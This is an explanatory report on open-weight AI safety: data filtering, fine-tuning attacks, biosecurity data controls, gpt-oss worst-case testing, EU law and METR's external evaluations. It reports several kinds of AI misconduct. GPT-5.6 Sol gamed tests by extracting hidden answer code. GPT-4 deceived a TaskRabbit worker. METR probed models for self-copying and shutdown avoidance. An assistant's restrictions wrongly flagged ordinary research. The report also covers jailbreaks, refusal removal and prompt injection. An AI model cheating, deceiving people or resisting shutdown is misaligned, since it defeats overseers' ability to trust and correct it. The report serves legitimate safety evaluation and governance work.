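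A commenter who discussed Wei's post went further, arguing that even with a perfect filter, a model with web access could look up the missing information. A very capable model might also work it out from general science, as human researchers originally did. To prevent this, a developer has to train the model not to use such information or monitor the model while people use it. If those safeguards work, the commenter argued, the developer doesn't need the filter.

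An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* supports the first part of this argument. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking largely prevented this improvement, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the abstract.

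The test made retrieval easy, because every prompt contained a passage with the answer. A real agent would have to find the passage, and a model with little knowledge of a subject may search for the wrong things. In 2025 the team thought that giving a model a search tool would add little to the danger, because a person could use the same tool without the model. Kyle O'Brien, the paper's lead author, has since changed his mind. In autumn 2026 he wrote that he knows how to code but still gets enormous help from AI agents that automate his experiments. He worried that his paper had made filtering look too good.

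Even so, O'Brien had a strong reply to Wei. A company can choose classifiers over filtering only if it controls the service around the model. The developer of an open-weight model lacks that control, so it needs a safeguard inside the weights, and filtering is one of the few available.

O'Brien also pointed out that Wei left out details that matter for judging Anthropic's results. Wei didn't say whether the filter was a simple word list or had several stages, or whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from the same fields. He didn't say whether the tests used textbook questions or realistic tasks, or how much harmless knowledge the models lost. Without these details, other labs can't tell whether filtering itself failed or Anthropic's filter was poor.

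The published results could support either view. Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested a filter that had a measurable but modest effect. *Deep Ignorance* offers some evidence that narrow filtering can work. One of its models used a looser classifier threshold, which removed about 2% of the documents in the second phase of training instead of about 5%, and still achieved roughly two-thirds of the stricter threshold's reduction in hazard scores. But that was a small model answering factual questions, while Wei was concerned with how much practical help a far more capable model could give.

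The commenter's conclusion also goes too far for closed models. It holds only if the other safeguards almost never fail, but FAR.AI jailbroke some leading models cheaply. After a successful jailbreak, a filtered model would still have to search for the information missing from its training data, which would give the company another chance to detect the misuse.

### A filtered model for most users, a full one for specialists

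Filtering could most harm scientists who work on the diseases it is meant to prevent. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* would have removed an article that mentioned both "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells". The paper's general tests don't measure whether a model can help a working virologist.

O'Brien's answer is to make two versions of a model. The developer pretrains a model on filtered data and copies it. The developer fine-tunes one copy as usual, and this version serves more than 99% of users. O'Brien suggests that its knowledge of sensitive subjects might reach first-year doctoral level. The developer trains the other copy further on the removed documents and offers it only to biologists and other specialists who register in advance.

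This would cost much less than two full training runs, which Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Roland and colleagues' removable modules would also avoid a second run, but O'Brien's plan can use an ordinary model design. Anthropic hasn't used the modules in any Claude model released to customers and isn't sure it ever will.

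O'Brien and colleagues suggest another option that needs only one model. Their experiment found that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. This is a weakness of filtering, but a company could use it to control access by connecting the model to a database of sensitive material only when a trusted user is logged in.

All these arrangements work for a closed service because the company handles every request, so it can check who a user is, keep records and close an account. If the company publishes the specialist version's weights, it loses that control. People who want to misuse the model would download the specialist version, and the filtered one would protect nobody. A leak from a single approved laboratory would have the same result.

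A developer could publish the weights of the filtered version and keep the specialist version on its own servers. This is safer, but an attacker with suitable documents could still train the public version the same way the developer trained the private one, so the developer would have to keep the removed documents secret. The developer would also gain little if a rival released an equally capable unfiltered model, as in the example of the five labs.

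### Models trained on genetic sequences

Some AI models learn from genetic sequences instead of text. They predict missing parts of DNA or proteins, and scientists use them to study mutations and design new molecules. The makers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. The makers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded viral proteins. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that these exclusions made both models worse at tasks involving viruses.

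A filter for genetic data is unusually easy to share. Sequence databases already label their entries by species, so a developer can exclude a group of viruses without training a classifier. Evo 2's filtered training set is also public, so other developers can use it unchanged. But an attacker can get well-labelled copies of the excluded sequences from the same databases.

Later tests showed that this protection was uneven. Boyi Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on others. The model quickly learned to predict a virus's sequence if the new training data included close relatives of that virus. When the data included only more distant relatives, the model improved much less, and in one case hardly at all.

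Fine-tuning also improved Evo 2's predictions of how mutations affect viruses. The predictions came close to those of an unfiltered protein model, although neither model was very accurate. The researchers could even extract some useful information from Evo 2's internal activity without fine-tuning. These tests show that leaving a group of viruses out of the training data doesn't reliably prevent a model from learning about them when the missing data is easy to download. They don't show that anyone could use the model to design a working virus, which is much harder than predicting a sequence.

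### Controlling the data at its source

Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the most dangerous biological data before any developer can train on it. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from each kind of data.

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing covered by the levels below; this includes the vast majority of biological data |
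| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | How viruses with the potential to cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive or avoid detection |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans more contagious, more harmful or harder to treat |
| 4 | How altered versions of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural ones |

Data at level 0 would stay completely open, and controls would get stricter at each higher level. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* estimates that only about 1% of biological data would face restrictions. Database operators could verify users, record every access, limit download sizes and plant false entries that reveal a thief.

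For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend *trusted research environments*. A scientist sends a program to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY already does this with health records in England. If someone trains a model on the most hazardous data, the model's weights would have to stay inside too. Existing environments don't handle large AI training runs, so governments would probably need to pay for new ones.

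This approach would filter the data once for all developers. A careless lab wouldn't have the restricted data, so other labs wouldn't need to trust it to run a filter. An AI agent couldn't find the data on the open web either, which partly answers Jerry Wei's objection. Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers could worry less about releasing open models if attackers had no suitable data for fine-tuning them.

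However, the proposal applies mainly to newly created data and can't recall sequences that people have already downloaded. It would do even less about the textbooks and papers that language models learn from. It also assumes that a model needs both viruses' genetic sequences and laboratory measurements of what the viruses do to become dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will spread. If larger models do this well, restricting the measurements won't be enough, and the levels will need revision.

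Restrictions could also slow the response to a new disease. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the case for data controls to a wider audience in *Science*. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how those controls would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But officials would have to recognise the outbreak first, and scientists may need earlier data on related viruses that were not yet a threat.

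Developers could use the levels even before any government restricts access. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is dangerous, so some developers make their best guess and voluntarily exclude viral data. An agreed classification would give every lab the expert judgement that a filter needs, without giving anyone a collection of hazardous documents.

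## Who is responsible for the safety of an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model may train it on a dataset that someone else collected, another company may fine-tune it, and a third may build it into an app. Each can do something about safety, but only while they control the model or the service through which people use it.

### From training data to user

| Who | What they can do | Where their influence ends |
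|---|---|---|
| Dataset maker | Leave hazardous documents out of a public collection | When others have copied the collection |
| Developer | Filter the data, train the model to refuse, test altered versions, delay or cancel the release | When the weights are public |
| Hosting site | Refuse a model, take it down, ask users to register | When users have their own copies |
| Company that fine-tunes the model | Strengthen or restore refusals, keep its version private | When it publishes its own version |
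| Cloud provider | Check who its customers are, look for misuse, close accounts | When a customer moves to other machines |
| Application builder | Add classifiers, limit what the model can do, monitor users | At the edge of its own product |
| Government tester | Test before release if the developer agrees, test afterwards without asking, warn the public | It can't change the copies |

Nobody can recall a model once an outsider has downloaded its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 24 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. For those 11 days the model was in practice closed, and Moonshot could still have corrected a fault, closed an account or cancelled the release of the weights. A developer that planned a longer interval could use that time for outside tests on real traffic.

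After the download, the only safeguards that a determined misuser can't leave out are those in the weights, and further training can weaken these. Much of the burden therefore falls on the dataset maker and the developer, who must act long before anyone can test the finished model. The developer has to decide what to filter before pretraining. If the filter turns out to be too weak, the developer has to repeat the training, which can take a lot of computing, or release the model anyway. Training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, for example, took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips.

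Cloud providers have more influence over large models than small ones. Users of gpt-oss-20b don't need a cloud provider, because the model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro has the same base as its predecessor, which had 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter took up 4.25 bits, as most do in gpt-oss, the weights would fill about 1.5 terabytes, or the memory of 19 H100 chips. Few criminals own that much hardware, so many would have to rent it from a company that could ask who they were. This safeguard will weaken as smaller models become more capable.

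### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is a useful case because the company tried to find out what an attacker could turn the model into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the experiment, criticises earlier safety tests of open models for examining only the version the developer released, which an attacker can change.

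OpenAI filtered the pretraining data with the filter it had used for GPT-4o, and trained the model to refuse unsafe requests. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), staff then acted as a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power and good data. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which removed its refusals. They then made two specialised versions, one trained to search the web and given expert material relevant to biological weapons, and the other trained on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text.

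OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach "High" capability, a level in its internal safety rules that calls for strong safeguards. The biology version did well on written questions. On a multiple-choice test of practical know-how, every model OpenAI tested scored above the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates. The models did worse when they had to troubleshoot failed laboratory procedures. None reached the median expert's score of 42% on ProtocolQA, a set of such problems.

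On professional-level challenges, the hacking version came within three percentage points of o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models. But no model could complete any of five simulated attacks on a whole network, even with hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that neither version had reached the High level.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to the biological abilities already available in downloadable models. It first compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1. SecureBio, which tested the models independently, found that the biology version generally did better than DeepSeek's model but worse than o3. During this work, Alibaba and Moonshot released stronger open models, and OpenAI found that these came close to the biology version on most tests. On at least one test the rival models had neither extra training nor web access, so the comparison probably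 understated what an attacker could do with them, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that its release would add little.

If every developer applies this second standard and each new model is only slightly better than the last one available, each release looks harmless while the abilities of downloadable models keep rising. The standard makes sense for judging a single release, but limiting dangerous abilities also requires a fixed threshold, such as OpenAI's High level.

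### What the outside reviewers changed

Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, examined OpenAI's method. They saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from applying the same method to an older model, o4-mini. They also had a one-hour session with the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

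Some of these changes made the test harder to pass. OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and a new set of troubleshooting problems that wasn't available online. It also replaced an outdated virology test and separated refusals from cases where the model didn't know the answer. Otherwise, a reader could mistake a refusal, which an attacker can remove, for a lack of ability.

OpenAI declined to rerun every test with a method that takes the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain. A reviewer had also recommended dropping ProtocolQA because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept the test as part of its threshold, saying that no other test gave the same safety signal.

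The review was narrow. METR (2025) worked under a confidentiality agreement and could recommend only work that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and the final guidelines excluded recommendations on safeguards. METR had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval and removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, which it says didn't alter its conclusions.

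OpenAI counts 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's own table counts 8. The difference probably comes from a request for clear criteria for the High level, which OpenAI lists as done. METR considers it only partly done because OpenAI said it had set biology thresholds in advance but didn't reveal them, the reasons for them or how it had recorded them. The reviewers could therefore improve the measurement but not check the decision OpenAI based on it.

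METR also points out that the test did not consider that a biotechnology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which would give others a more capable model than the one OpenAI tested. More generally, OpenAI estimated the worst case with the methods and data of 2025, but people can still download the weights and will be able to use better methods on them.

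### What developers documented in late 2026

Moonshot did more than reuse an existing filter for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material on hacking from both the training documents and the practice environments used for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It also published the drop in hacking scores described earlier. But Maier notes that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report. Outsiders have been able to test the public version since 4 November, but they would also need the unfiltered version to measure the filter's effect.

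According to AsiaOne, Moonshot aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a looser standard than OpenAI's for gpt-oss, which compared the model with others that people could download. The absolute frontier also includes closed models, whose developers can block hackers. A model could therefore meet Moonshot's standard even if it were better at hacking than any other downloadable model.

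Moonshot may have had legal reasons for caution too. A week before the launch, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. The measures were still drafts, but they could matter to a Chinese company whose weights anyone abroad can download.

It is unclear whether Amazon filtered dangerous material out of the training data for Ergo, its open-weight model of 1 December 2026, or whether outsiders tested the model before release. The same is true of Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October. Amazon (2026) leads its announcement with coding scores, speed and price, reporting that Ergo completes a typical programming task in 14 minutes for $1.41. Companies write launch posts for customers, so a post that didn't mention safety work wouldn't show that the company had done none. Customers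 who want to compare the three models still need to know what, if anything, each company filtered out, what an altered version of its model could do and who checked.

Amazon's case also shows how publishing weights limits the usefulness of shared threat reports. Amazon belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and can learn about a new jailbreak from other members. It can then protect the copies of Ergo that it hosts and improve the next version, but the copies on other people's machines will stay vulnerable.

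Disclosure of training data is poor across the field. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Fuller disclosure is possible. According to the report, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

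### How far open models trail closed ones

If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, defenders have until an open model catches up to prepare for a version without enforceable safeguards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this interval as the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on an index of general ability and the day the weights of an open model with the same score became public.

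K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Raschka put it at 93 days on 3 December. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind on release and 177 two days later. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average lag of four months for the best open models in early 2026.

The lag seems to be longer in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's estimate for October 2026, before the weights of K3.1 Pro were public. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was then the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the shorter estimate given earlier, four to seven months, on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The two organisations used different tests,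 so the figures don't show that the gap widened in the autumn.

The choice of test also affects the measured lag in general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Open models may do better on public tests because their training data includes similar questions. If so, a lag calculated from public tests underestimates how long defenders have before open models catch up. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, and a lab that warned defenders at that stage would give them more time.

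Defenders can use the time to search their own software for flaws using the better closed model, fix them and get the fixes to users. But publishing a fix can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with Firefox, a browser whose code is public. GLM-5.3 analysed security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. A lag of several months therefore helps most when updates reach users quickly, and does little for a hospital that runs old software nobody maintains.

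Moonshot argues that open-weight models can help with this problem because more organisations can use them to inspect old systems that get little attention. That is plausible where someone has the skill and authority to repair the flaws the model finds, but an attacker can exploit those flaws without permission or a working repair.

A lag of a few months between closed and open models helps less in defending against biological threats than against cyberattacks. Software companies can distribute a fix overnight, but developing and producing a vaccine takes much longer, and so does persuading every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders. For biology, the lag is more useful as a warning to developers. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability, developers of open models can expect their own models to have it soon and decide what to filter from the training data before the next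 pretraining run.

The Decoder reports UK AISI's warning that the narrower gap in hacking ability leaves defenders less time. Safeguards have not kept up with ability. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety group SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. US government testers at CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

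### What academic and non-profit groups can contribute

Academic and non-profit groups are free to study open models and publish what they find. But answering questions about filtering usually requires training a model, which costs far more than testing a finished one.

O'Brien and colleagues relied on others for much of the hardware they used for *Deep Ignorance*. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips on which they developed their filters, and they ran their fine-tuning attacks on Isambard, a British academic supercomputer. They expect falling chip prices and better software to bring more outsiders into pretraining research.

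The most useful next experiment would be a study of *scaling laws*, which describe how a result changes with a model's size and the computing used to train it. Researchers train a series of models, fit a curve to the results and use it to estimate the result at sizes they can't train. Existing experiments partly disagree on whether the effect of filtering gets stronger or weaker as models grow, and such a study could help settle the question. In 2026 Kyle O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, another safety research group, had wanted to do one but lacked the computing power. He hoped they could start that year, though perhaps not until the second half.

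Training gpt-oss-120b once would cost roughly $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, about nine times the value of the computing contract for all the pretraining in *Deep Ignorance*. A scaling study could use smaller models, but it would need a filtered and an unfiltered version at every size, and its forecast would be less reliable the larger the gap in size between its largest model and the models people worry about. O'Brien said he would be delighted if Anthropic published such a study itself. A company could also donate the computing time and let outsiders choose the experiment, which would reveal less about its training data than publishing its own study.

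Outside researchers can also run into safeguards on the closed models they use as assistants. O'Brien found that Claude Fable's restrictions on AI research flagged some of his work on making training runs more efficient, so he had to use a weaker model. He didn't yet know how much this would slow his safety research. Such restrictions affect small groups most, because a large lab can use its own models internally without them.

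### The missing tools

At the Columbia Convening, a 2024 meeting organised by Mozilla and Columbia University, participants looked at open-model safety mainly from application developers' point of view. Working groups prepared for six weeks, then the participants listed the tools developers could use at each stage of their work and looked for gaps.

François and colleagues report that few safety tests existed for models that handle images or sound, and few in languages other than English. A builder who wants an assistant for Swahili-speaking farmers, for example, may have no good way to compare the safety of two models. Defences for agents were also weak, particularly against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. A filter that checks each message separately may miss an attack that spreads a harmful task over several harmless-looking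 steps. The meeting's research priorities included safeguards for agents, content filters that can adapt to new uses, and better ways for affected communities to help decide what counts as harm.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) sets out 16 unsolved problems in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after release. It starts from the premise that anyone can modify an open-weight model, use it unobserved and share it permanently. Developers therefore need ways to make safeguards survive fine-tuning and to estimate in advance what attackers could achieve.

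The two lists complement each other. An application builder could adopt most of the tools on the Convening's list soon after someone builds them. Several of the problems Casper and colleagues describe may have no complete solution, because a person with enough data and computing power can always train a model on whatever it lacks.

### Should the developer or the user carry the responsibility?

The argument for holding downstream users responsible starts from the fact that the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. François and colleagues maintain that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model. They cite research on speech-to-text software that added to patients' records racial remarks and treatments that nobody had mentioned. A model's developer may not know that a clinic uses it, but the company that sells the transcription software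 does, and can compare transcripts with recordings or have doctors approve them.

OpenAI similarly relies on builders. Its model card says that companies will sometimes have to add safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's products. The card also reports that the gpt-oss models were worse than o4-mini at following an operator's instructions when a user's message contradicted them, so a builder can't depend on written instructions alone. OpenAI left the models' reasoning text unrestricted so that builders could monitor it for misbehaviour, but the text can contain material that violates OpenAI's policies, so builders should filter it before showing it to users.

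This argument works well for accidents and for misuse by a builder's customers, but it fails when the person who downloads the model wants to cause harm. That person is the application builder, and has no customers to protect and no reputation to lose. François and colleagues observe that, without stable regulation, companies often adopt safeguards because they fear for their reputation.

Defenders of openness reply with an argument from cybersecurity. François and colleagues quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which says most security experts think publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who will often get the tools anyway. The argument holds fairly well for hacking, where attackers and defenders can use the same tool to find a flaw and the owner can repair it. It is much weaker for biology, because nobody can repair human bodies in the same way.

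The opposite view is that only the developer can be responsible, since nobody later in the chain can stop someone determined to misuse the model. The developer also knows most about the training data and is the only one who can decide not to release the weights. But a developer can't foresee every use, and METR's example of the start-up shows that someone else can add a dangerous ability later. If a biology company adds one and publishes the result, it makes the same irreversible decision as the first developer and should have to do the same tests.

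A harder objection is that developers don't yet know how to make an open model safe against a well-equipped attacker. In autumn 2026 O'Brien no longer thought filtering was enough and wanted developers to invest at once in training methods that make models resist tampering, but warned that the necessary science seemed very hard. Until that science exists, the only dependable safeguard for a model that would be too dangerous after fine-tuning is to keep its weights private. The developer could still offer the model through an API and release the weights once defenders had prepared. But it would lose some of the customers who want to run a model on their own machines, and they could go to a less careful competitor.

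Responsibility should depend on the kind of harm. The developer should be responsible for what a capable attacker could get the model to do with access to its weights, because no one else can prevent it. Application builders should be responsible for mistakes and misuse within their products, where they can see what goes wrong. Anyone who adds a dangerous ability and republishes the model should take on the developer's duties for that ability.

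### What European Union rules require

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility in a roughly similar way. Since August 2025 it has required developers of new general-purpose models to document how they made each model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence, with information on its design and use, is exempt from the first two duties but not the other two. The summary describes the main sources of data in broad terms, so another lab won't learn from it how a safety filter worked.

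The exemption ends if a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning that its abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply whether or not the weights are open, although protecting the weights against theft has little effect once the developer has published them.

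gpt-oss-120b probably falls below this threshold. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so 2.1 million H100-hours at full speed would come to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But on computing power alone, the law would not have required the worst-case test that OpenAI chose to do.

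Application builders have separate duties if they use AI for purposes that the Act considers high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, also affects them because it treats software as a product whose maker can be liable for defects. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for defects in that software. It is less certain how courts would treat a free model that a company releases to attract customers to its cloud service.

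The rules are weakest for people who modify a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model generally becomes its provider, with a developer's duties, only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be about 700,000 chip-hours. The fine-tuning attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 chip-hours. A start-up could restore dangerous knowledge to an open model and publish the result while staying far below the threshold.

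## What external pre-deployment testing involves

Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, but outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says developers invite outsiders because they can confirm safety claims, use their own methods and supply expertise the company lacks. Charnock and colleagues observe that outside evaluators have mostly worked through external interfaces, although much of the risk depends on how a company uses its models internally.

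### Which tests are external and pre-deployment

A test is *external* if an organisation that the developer neither owns nor controls runs it and reaches its own conclusions. It is *pre-deployment* if it happens before the developer releases the model to the public. A test can meet both conditions even if the tester is biased or the test happens too late to change anything.

A paid contractor counts as an external tester if it designs the tests and judges the results itself, but not if it only runs the lab's own tests and hands over the scores. Even an external tester may judge a client leniently to keep its business. The AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on what they find, so a fixed fee for the test would be acceptable. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR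 takes no payment for its evaluations. Companies do give it free use of their models, which it also uses for research and engineering.

A rival company can also be an external tester. It has skilled staff, its own test sets and a motive to look hard for faults. But it gains from a competitor's bad publicity, and if the two companies are testing each other, both may soften their reports.

Suppose a lab has announced a launch for 1 June and receives the tester's report on 30 May. The test was pre-deployment, but it can affect the release only if the lab is willing to postpone. If the tester finishes in July, the report may help with the next model, but the public will have been using this one during the test.

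The hardest case is a model that the company's own staff already use. Testing it still counts as pre-deployment because the public doesn't have the model yet. But Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model could do serious harm during internal use, for example by trying to corrupt the training of its successor. To prevent this, outsiders would have to test the model before internal use begins, which is a separate and much rarer arrangement.

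### One test from contract to publication

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) described in June, went through most of the usual steps.

METR first signed a confidentiality agreement, under which OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the test as robust oversight. In exchange for accepting these terms, METR saw technical details that OpenAI would not have given to someone free to publish them.

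The next step is to choose which version of the model to test, since developers save many during training. An early version leaves more time to correct faults but may behave differently from the released one. METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which, as the name suggests, lacked the usual guardrails.

METR accessed both through an API, so the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. A company can protect internal records with a *secure enclave*, a closed computing environment where an auditor can work on confidential material without taking a copy away. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one used in an audit of Google DeepMind by AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute that was not paid for the work.

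METR then ran its software tasks and began to calculate a *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve gives the chance of success at a task of length *t* as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *h* is the time horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

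An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about 30 minutes. Those two figures make *b* about 0.82. On this curve, the model would complete a 20-hour task about one time in six.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

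| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

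Testers also have to draw out a model's full ability, which they call *elicitation*. Results depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, stores its notes and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better at simulated cyberattacks when the harness preserved the important parts of a long session. Results also depend on the token budget. UK AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on such tasks by up to 59%. Results were still improving at 100 million tokens, so even those scores are a lower bound on what the model can do.

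OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own harness for programming, but this doesn't guarantee a strong result. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated that Codex would have produced a time horizon of less than an hour, far below the figure from METR's own harness. An evaluator who used only Codex would have badly underestimated the model.

After testing, the evaluator shares its findings with the developer. If the evaluator has found a jailbreak, the developer may be able to block it by updating a classifier. Fixing bad behaviour in the model itself usually requires more training, and the evaluator then has to repeat the test on the new version. Launching immediately after ten days of testing leaves no time for this.

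An external tester's findings may be published on the day of a model's release or much later. METR's September 2026 summary on Claude Opus 5.5 has the same date as Anthropic's safety report on the model. METR's November 2026 summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared 47 days after METR recorded its observations. In both cases, METR wrote the first draft, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off.

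### Levels of access

The access an evaluator gets limits what the results can establish.

| What the tester can use | What it can support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary interface | How well the product's safeguards withstood particular attacks | Whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it |
| A version without safeguards | That the model can do a task, or failed despite strong elicitation | Whether the safeguards would stop a real user |
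| Visible reasoning | That the model cheated, or appeared to recognise the test | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Training records | Whether test answers were in the training data, or training encouraged the model to hide its reasoning | How the model will behave in new situations |
| Weights | What an attacker could restore by fine-tuning, and what the model's internal activity reveals | What an attacker with better methods or data could do |

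An evaluator may have one of these kinds of access without another. Open-weight models are usually released without training records, while an evaluator of a closed model may learn a lot about its training without having the weights.

Evaluators can sometimes rely on a company's written assurances instead of direct access. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities, that no training had directly pressured the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR published a summary of these assurances and stated that it had not verified them. Readers can therefore see which parts of the conclusion depend on OpenAI's word, but the assurances can't replace the underlying records.

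Deeper access also increases the risk of a leak, which a company can limit by keeping the material on its own machines and dividing the work among testers.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos 5.2

METR's list of evaluations begins in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude. METR tested whether the models could obtain money and computing power, copy themselves to other machines and avoid shutdown. It used early versions, which it could not fine-tune, and did not test the final version of GPT-4. It concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself without help.

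In one exercise, GPT-4 persuaded a worker from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The model told the worker that it had a vision impairment. A researcher helped with parts of the task, so the episode is better evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone than that it could carry out such a plan alone.

By November 2025, METR had a much more systematic method. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 170 tasks, with up to 32 million tokens for each attempt, though going beyond 5 million helped little. Staff read many of the failed attempts by an earlier version of the model to check whether the tasks were fair. When they left out seven faulty tasks, the model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, but this didn't affect the conclusion.

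METR then projected the trend forward so that its judgement would cover OpenAI's next six months of development as well as the finished model. Its worst-case estimate for April 2026 was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for a model to speed up AI research tenfold or to keep itself running independently on stolen resources. METR assumed that no breakthrough would disrupt the trend.

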